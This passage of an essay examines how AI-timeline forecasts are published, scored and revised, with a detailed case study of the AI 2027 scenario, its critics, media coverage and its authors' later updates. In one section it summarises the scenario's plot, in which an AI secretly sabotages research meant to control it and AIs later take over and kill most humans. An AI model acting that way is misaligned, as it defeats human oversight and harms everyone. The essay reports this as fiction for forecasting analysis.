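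Yearly probabilities, which Lehmann recommends, are better scored as the chance that the milestone arrives in each year given that it hasn't arrived before. Scoring cumulative probabilities counts the 2027 result twice, because a milestone that hasn't arrived by the end of 2028 hadn't arrived by the end of 2027 either. The invented distribution in the first section gave 10% for 2027 and 18% for 2028. If the milestone doesn't arrive in 2027, the probability to score for 2028 is 18 divided by 90, or 20%. If it doesn't arrive in 2028 either, the Brier scores for the two years are 0.01 and 0.04, compared with 0.16 each year for a rival who said 40% both times.

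### How to revise a forecast

Forecasters should announce in advance when they will revise, for example every six months and after certain major events. Otherwise, they may revise more quickly when news supports their views than when it contradicts them. A fixed schedule also makes a change look routine, which should reduce the reluctance to revise that Prendergast and Stole described.

The new forecast should appear next to the old one. Cotra's would look like this:

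| | September 2020 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2030 | not stated | 15% |
| Chance by 2036 | about 15% | 35% |
| Median | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| Chance by 2050 | about 50% | 60% |
| What the AI must be able to do | Almost everything that people do in remote jobs, especially research | Most of the work of machine-learning research |

The last row is easy to overlook. Cotra's median moved ten years earlier partly because she had chosen an easier milestone. She now thought that AI able to automate AI research would transform the world almost as quickly as AI able to automate all of science. She also cited unexpectedly fast progress and new ideas about how much training would be necessary. When forecasters change a definition, they should also give a date for the old one, so that readers can see how much of the change comes from new evidence. They should also record separately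 any shift in the median that comes only from the passage of time.

Because the new forecast gave several probabilities and not just a median, readers could check it for consistency. One reader calculated that it implied a 3.75% chance per year from 2036 to 2040 but only 1% per year in the 2040s, and found the drop surprisingly steep. Cotra replied that companies could not keep increasing their spending so fast forever, so the yearly chance should eventually fall. She agreed that the numbers might change if she thought about them more.

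A revision is more useful if readers can repeat the calculation. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumes that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 170 days, and concludes that AI will complete one-month tasks 80% of the time in about four years. Four years is about 8.6 doublings, so if a month of work is 167 hours, the implied starting task length is about 26 minutes. At that pace, models would have managed tasks of little more than an hour by May 2026. METR's figure that month was 3.1 hours, so readers could see that progress was faster than assumed. Restarting from 3.1 hours with the same doubling time moves the date from the second half of 2029 to about the start of that year, and a shorter doubling time would move it earlier.

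### Signs that a release is going wrong

The most common problem is that the headline number spreads without its range. This happened to Cotra's update within about a day. The title of a post linking to it, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022), gave only the two medians (TAI stands for transformative AI). A reader asked for the word "median" and a mention of the 15% chance by 2030, so that people wouldn't think Cotra saw no danger before 2040. Most members of that forum know what a median is, and a newspaper headline would probably have left out even more.

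Forecasters can reduce the risk that a number spreads without its range by writing the short version themselves. The range should be in the title or first sentence and on every chart, because people copy charts without the text. A title with a single year, such as *AI 2027*, gives readers a date without a range. If the bare number spreads anyway, the forecaster should send a corrected sentence to the most widely read outlets within days. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles warned that people may react badly if they come to feel misled by estimates that the media reported as certain. They may then blame the forecaster, even if someone else left out the uncertainty.

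Another warning sign is that users act on a scenario's illustrative details. An investor might buy shares in a company because the scenario shows it winning, or an official might plan for the exact month a fictional crisis begins. The forecaster should list the few claims meant to guide decisions, give a probability for each, and say that the rest is illustration. If that doesn't work, a second scenario with the same main event but different details should make it clearer which parts are illustrative.

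Other signs have simpler remedies:

- People quote an old number after a revision. Put a dated notice at the top of the old page with a link to the new one, and leave the old text in place so that others can still check it.
- People treat a draft as an organisation's official view. State on the first page whose view it is, and set a date by which a final version will replace it or the author will withdraw it.
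- Companies use the forecast to raise money or to justify rushing. Stop promoting the parts that explain how to build the technology, and publish what current systems still can't do.
- Nobody mentions a decision that the forecast changed. Ask a few of the intended users why. The forecast may need a different audience, or it may not be worth updating.

### An order of choices

1. Name the users whose decisions could change, and their deadlines. If there are none, keep the forecast private or store a sealed copy.
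2. Separate the number from the reasoning. Withhold only the parts that would help someone do harm, and say that something is missing.
3. Fix the definition, the scoring rule and the dates for scoring and revision.
4. Show a draft to a few critics for a limited time, including at least one who expects to disagree.
5. Choose the smallest audience that includes the users from step 1 and can still find the errors. For many forecasts this will be the general public.
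6. Publish one sentence with the central number, the range and any condition. Add the model if outsiders can check it, and a scenario if users can't picture what the number would mean for them.
7. Watch how people use the forecast in the first weeks, correct misquotations quickly, and revise on the announced dates with the old numbers next to the new ones.

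## AI 2027: the decision and its results, April 2025 to November 2026

On 3 April 2025 five people published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes human abilities in 2027 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). They predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did, and offered the story as their best guess about how. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write it. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, who had an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, and Scott Alexander, author of the blog Astral Codex Ten, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

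### What happens in the story

In AI 2027, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. By early 2026, AI software improves 1.5 times as fast with their help as it would with human researchers alone. In early 2027 the leading company, called OpenBrain in the scenario, has almost fully automated its coding, and China steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) of its best model. OpenBrain's AIs then design better AIs, which in turn design even better ones. Within about a year, this "intelligence explosion" leads to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

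In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff notice signs that their AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. With China only a few months behind, a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. If it votes to keep racing, AIs run almost everything by 2030 and kill nearly all humans with a biological weapon. If it votes to slow down, the company switches to a safer design, which works. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 podcast interview, Lifland agreed that humanity is luckier in the second ending than it should expect to be.

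### Why the authors published, and what they believed

Lifland told AXRP that many people talked about AI taking over but almost nobody had worked through how it would happen. A concrete story gives critics something to disagree with and helps people who agree with it decide what to work on. It also feels more urgent than an abstract argument, so more people finish it. The authors offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. They wrote that they aimed for accuracy and that the story was "not a recommendation or exhortation".

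They added the hopeful ending partly to show what success might involve, and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. The title could also make them look too confident, because they considered 2027 only the most likely single year, or close to it. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for AGI changed from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and that Lifland's was 2031. Lifland said that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

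Lifland's own forecast was also later than those of the model he had helped to build. The model's two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do an AI company's programming far faster and more cheaply than its staff. Lifland's median was 2030, because he thought the model might be badly designed or leave something out. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

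The authors knew that most of the story's details would be wrong. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the exact goals the AI has in the story. He also pointed out that a story made only of the most likely event each month would be too uneventful. An event with a 3% chance each month would never appear in it, although it would have a 63% chance of happening at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027.

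### The criticism of the timelines model

titotal, the physicist whose criticism of the model came up earlier, read the code and found problems in the mathematics, the evidence and the presentation.

The model started from METR's figure for the best AI's time horizon, which was then 15 minutes. The forecasters gave about 40% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, the one after that about 3.6, and so on. However many doublings there are, the total never exceeds 45 months:

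*4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months*

On this curve, AI can do tasks of unlimited length in under four years, whatever it can do today. When one reader changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

titotal fitted two different curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted almost equally well, but on one the time horizon became infinite by 2030, and on the other it reached only a few months, so the data could not show which curve was right.

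The model also assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research and would increasingly do so. When titotal ran the formula for this speedup backwards to 2022, it implied that researchers were then working at about 60% of the speed they would have had without AI. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools made progress 3–30% faster over that period.

The presentation made the forecast look better supported than it was. The authors showed a curve fitted to scores on the RE-Bench benchmark, but the simulations used dates the forecasters had chosen by judgement. titotal at first called this a falsehood, then apologised after finding the dates in a table. The most widely shared chart did not come from the forecasting model either. It had one wrong data point and left out the two oldest AI models. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures* had reported that OpenAI's newest models landed on "the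 faster curve we predicted", but if that was the curve in the chart, the forecasting model had not produced it.

Lifland checked the critique for errors before titotal published it. He agreed that the chart did not represent the model, withdrew one of the arguments for the faster curve and promised changes to the write-up. In July 2025 his median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. Publication was clearly useful here, because an outsider found mistakes that helped change a forecaster's mind. But the authors, who had shown drafts to hundreds of people before release, could have had most of that benefit at that stage by paying a sceptic to read 300 lines of code.

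### Did the forecast strengthen the race with China?

The group counted almost a million visitors to the website in the first few weeks. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* reports that he mentioned it in a May 2025 interview about the AI arms race between the United States and China.

When the interviewer asked Vance about pausing AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The essay *se gyges response to ai 2027* quotes this answer and concludes that if AI 2027 was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, it failed completely. The essay argues that only readers who already cared a lot about AI safety would think safety was the main point, and that others would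 remember China stealing the model.

This is a reasonable worry. Race models suggest that information does the most harm when rivals are hostile and a small lead nearly settles the race, and the story describes that kind of race. But the interview doesn't show that the story changed Vance's mind. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that he told a summit in Paris in February 2025, two months before AI 2027 came out, that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He seems to have read the story's warning about racing and kept the view he already had.

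The White House had also heard the early date before. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House science office to expect AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all publicly predicted AGI within five years. AI 2027 added a detailed account of how AI might escape control, along with the theft and the race.

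It is just as hard to credit the scenario with making policy more cautious. Platformer reports that in May 2026 a new frontier model led the administration to start reconsidering the risks. Officials who had read the scenario may have understood the model's significance sooner, but nobody has produced evidence of this.

The evidence that the authors gained access to policymakers is stronger. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. In July he and five co-authors had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI companies and spreading power among more companies and countries. Axios covered the proposal before its release and introduced the group by mentioning AI 2027. Kokotajlo was already known for his public break with OpenAI, so AI 2027 probably doesn't explain all of this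 attention.

### "Officially postponed"

The table below gives the two main authors' medians for AGI, which they also call Top-Expert-Dominating AI. They define it as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
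| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that AI seemed to be progressing somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, and that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had called the scenario a work of fiction, treated this as an admission of failure in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He wrote that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was". He also wrote that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was angry that he had been "sold a bill of goods".

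Marcus read too much into the change. A median of 2030 is compatible with arrival before Trump's term ends in January 2029. Marcus had made a stronger point in an earlier critique, where he said that events were very unlikely to go exactly as the story described, and the authors agreed.

He also claimed that the United States had built its AI policy on the scenario, and that such stories work as marketing for companies that want investors to believe AGI is close. To support the claim about policy, he said that the authors' ideas had spread through podcasts popular with officials, and that podcast hosts had refused to let him reply. That supports a complaint about one-sided debate, but he did not identify a policy that officials would have decided differently without the scenario. The marketing effect he described could easily happen, but he named no investor who had acted on the scenario.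 If Krishnan felt misled, that was a loss of credibility with an important reader. The only account of it here comes from a critic, and it does not show whether Krishnan later ignored advice he should have taken.

On 22 November 2025, the authors added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been the year they considered most likely and that their median estimates were later. The note came more than seven months after publication, too late to prevent the next misunderstanding.

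At the end of December they released a new model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the April model had, largely because they now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. The Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast, and other papers reprinted the story, including the Irish Examiner under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. According to HotNews.ro's account of the story, the new forecast was that AI would automate coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027, with superintelligence in 2034.

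The AI Futures Project listed several mistakes in this coverage. Reporters had compared the most likely year from April 2025 with a typical result from the new model. They had also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, when the default settings were Lifland's. Comparing 2027 with 2034 gives a delay of seven years, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half.

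The journalists' mistake was partly understandable. The authors admitted that they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. The model's forecast had also moved by several years, so the journalists were right that something substantial had changed.

### Grading the scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the story with events and estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on schedule. Their numerical predictions included these:

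| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software fixes), mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The graders got 65% by averaging predictions within categories such as revenue and benchmarks, then combining the category averages. If they had counted each prediction equally, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. They thought equal weighting was a worse measure and, to their credit, published the lower figure, though they were still grading their own predictions.

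The error in the chart also made AI progress look well behind schedule to anyone checking against it, when progress was on schedule according to the model. METR's time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the story, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve.

At 65% of the story's pace, AI's progress from automating coding to superintelligence, which takes a year in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, and allowing for that moved the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026 they added a note that new data put the pace nearer 75%, and in August they said 70–90%. Without allowing for slower growth, the period would start in about August 2027 at 75% and about March 2027 at 90%. A 2027 start was therefore still possible when critics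 were calling it postponed, though the grading alone made a later date more likely.

### The earlier dates of 2026

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward the forecast dates for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

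Part of this change came from new measurements. METR had revised its tests, newer models had kept up the fast trend, and Kokotajlo now estimated that time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. But he also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new pace. So roughly a third of his revision came from his new opinion about what an Automated Coder would need.

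By August the authors had added two other ways to forecast when an Automated Coder would arrive, one based on companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

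*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives these forecasts, on the assumption that companies go as fast as they technically can:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

The forecasters' first dates are only five months apart, although their last dates differ by 40 years. Someone who should prepare for a 10% risk can therefore act without deciding which forecaster is right.

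### The update of November 2026

On 5 November METR published a report on Anthropic. Researchers had spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. They found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a company index of AI capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive.

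The evidence is hard for outsiders to assess. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Associated Press) reports that Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could say about its more detailed estimates, and that METR's researchers disagreed on some points. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. Ajeya Cotra, whose draft report appeared earlier and who now works at METR, said that the debate most urgently needed more and better evidence.

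Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought the group's dates forward sharply. METR had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration from 1 to 1.9 times the historical pace, which means AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the historical one. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

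All the authors now thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. Their estimates of the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quoted Lifland as saying his own median for a Superhuman AI Researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

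Lifland and colleagues compared several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's judgement about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
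| Run the full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold pace | February 2027 |

These results are less independent than they look, because the first and last methods use versions of the same model, and several of the others rely on data from Anthropic or reports by its staff. The last method is also weak because what actually happened had a probability of under 4% in its model. Lifland and colleagues kept the few simulations that came close and took the date from those. They also began to question the model, but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. The dates are weak evidence if those simulations matched the data for the wrong reasons.

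METR also said that an overall acceleration of 1.3-fold to 3-fold would not surprise it. If the overall acceleration were 1.3-fold, the part due to AI would be only about 1.24-fold. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they had hurried to publish and might have made modelling errors, but they thought any such errors were very unlikely to change their main conclusions.

The revision also reversed the previous winter's main change. In December 2025 the authors had moved their dates later, mostly because they expected AI to help less with AI research. In November 2026 they moved them earlier, mostly because AI seemed to be helping much more than they had expected. Outsiders can barely observe how much AI helps with this research.

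### Evidence for slower progress

About a week after the update, OpenAI released fuller data on its own research. On a measure similar to METR's, it found that progress had sped up only slightly, according to Mother Jones. Its staff still found AI very useful, and many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI resources a day.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used company data to argue that AI is much less capable at real work than on benchmarks. At 80% success, AI handled tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tests were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. He found that the original AI 2027 curve was more than 100 times too high, and that the gap had widened between June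 and October.

Some of this gap comes from different ways of measuring. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. Even after adjusting for that, the AI 2027 curve would be at least ten times too high. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, so companies could still have sped up progress by spending more on experiments or staff.

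Naam's figures are compatible with the finding that AI is speeding up research, since a company can gain a lot from an AI that reliably does only 16-minute tasks if its staff hand over thousands of them. But the figures count against the next step in AI 2027's forecast, in which AI replaces the researchers altogether. If AI still fails at one in five of these tasks, a company that dismissed its researchers next year would be taking a large risk.

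Zvi took a middle position. He thought the move towards earlier dates was right but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also warned against plans that depend on superintelligence either arriving or not arriving in 2027.

### Was publishing the right decision?

Nobody yet knows what will happen in 2027, and the answer would not settle whether the authors were right to publish in 2025. The effects so far are:

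| Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Large readership, including the vice-president | Documented |
| Outside criticism that improved the model | Documented |
| Access to Congress | Documented, though Kokotajlo was already well known |
| Safer policy or better-prepared users | Asserted, with no decision traced to the forecast |
| News stories that misreported the authors' views | Documented |
| Lost trust among officials | One adviser's annoyance, reported by a critic |
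| A stronger race with China | Asserted, and Vance already favoured racing |
| Easier fundraising for AI companies | Asserted |

The largest possible benefits and costs have only been asserted, so a judgement of the decision to publish has to rest on what the authors could reasonably have expected in April 2025. The first question is whether anyone should have acted on their probabilities.

Their medians set limits on those probabilities. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, so the four calendar years from 2025 to 2028 had a total probability of at least 50%, and the likeliest of them had at least 12.5%. The likeliest was 2027. His chance of AGI by the end of 2027 was therefore between 12.5% and 50%. Lifland's median was 2031, which spreads at least 50% over seven years. His likeliest year had at least 7%, and 2027 was at or near it. The cost-loss rule then gives this advice for different thresholds:

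| User's threshold | On Kokotajlo's forecast | On Lifland's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Be ready for 2027 | Be ready for 2027 |
| 10% | Be ready for 2027 | Unclear for 2027 |
| 30% | Unclear for 2027; be ready by the end of 2028 | Unclear for 2027; be ready by the end of 2031 |
| 60% | Don't prepare for 2027 | Don't prepare for any date before 2031 |

Even for readers who doubted it, the forecast justified cheap precautions against very large losses, such as protecting model weights from theft or hiring people who can test AI systems. Someone who gave half the weight to Kokotajlo's forecast and half to their own estimate of a 1% chance of AGI in 2027 would still arrive at nearly 7%. The forecast did not justify expensive and irreversible steps that make sense only if AGI arrives in 2027. For decisions with thresholds between these two cases, users needed a probability for each year, which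 the medians don't provide.

Publishing AI 2027 was probably the right decision on this evidence. Many officials and institutions weren't expecting AGI soon and could prepare with little effort, while AI companies already knew the dates and much of the technical picture. The most serious reason for caution was that the story might intensify the race with China, because a small increase in that danger could outweigh a lot of preparation. But the main elements of the race were already being discussed publicly, so withholding the story would probably have prevented little of it.

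The authors handled the title less well. Alexander subtitled his publication-day announcement on Astral Codex Ten "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", so the team knew that the title differed from the lead author's median. Calling the scenario *AI 2028* would have matched that median, but critics could still have announced a postponement when the lead author said "around 2030". A title without a year would have avoided that headline, but perhaps attracted fewer readers. Putting both medians directly under the existing title would have taken almost no effort and given journalists the right numbers to compare.

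These changes would have mattered to someone with a threshold of 30%, who might have taken 2027 as the date to plan for, and to officials like Krishnan, who might have seen the later revisions as smaller, but not to a user with a threshold of 5%, who should have prepared anyway. The November 2026 update repeats the mistake. Its full title says that it "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but the text puts the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35–65%.

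Events in 2027 will test this newer forecast more strongly than the original. If the year ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, that will be consistent with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians of April 2025 but will count against what all the authors said in November 2026. If Top-Expert-Dominating AI hasn't arrived either, the evidence will favour an author who gave its arrival a 35% chance over one who gave it 65% by nearly 2 to 1. This test depends on companies continuing at full speed. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported the call. If they slow down substantially, a late arrival will be weak evidence about whether the forecast was right.
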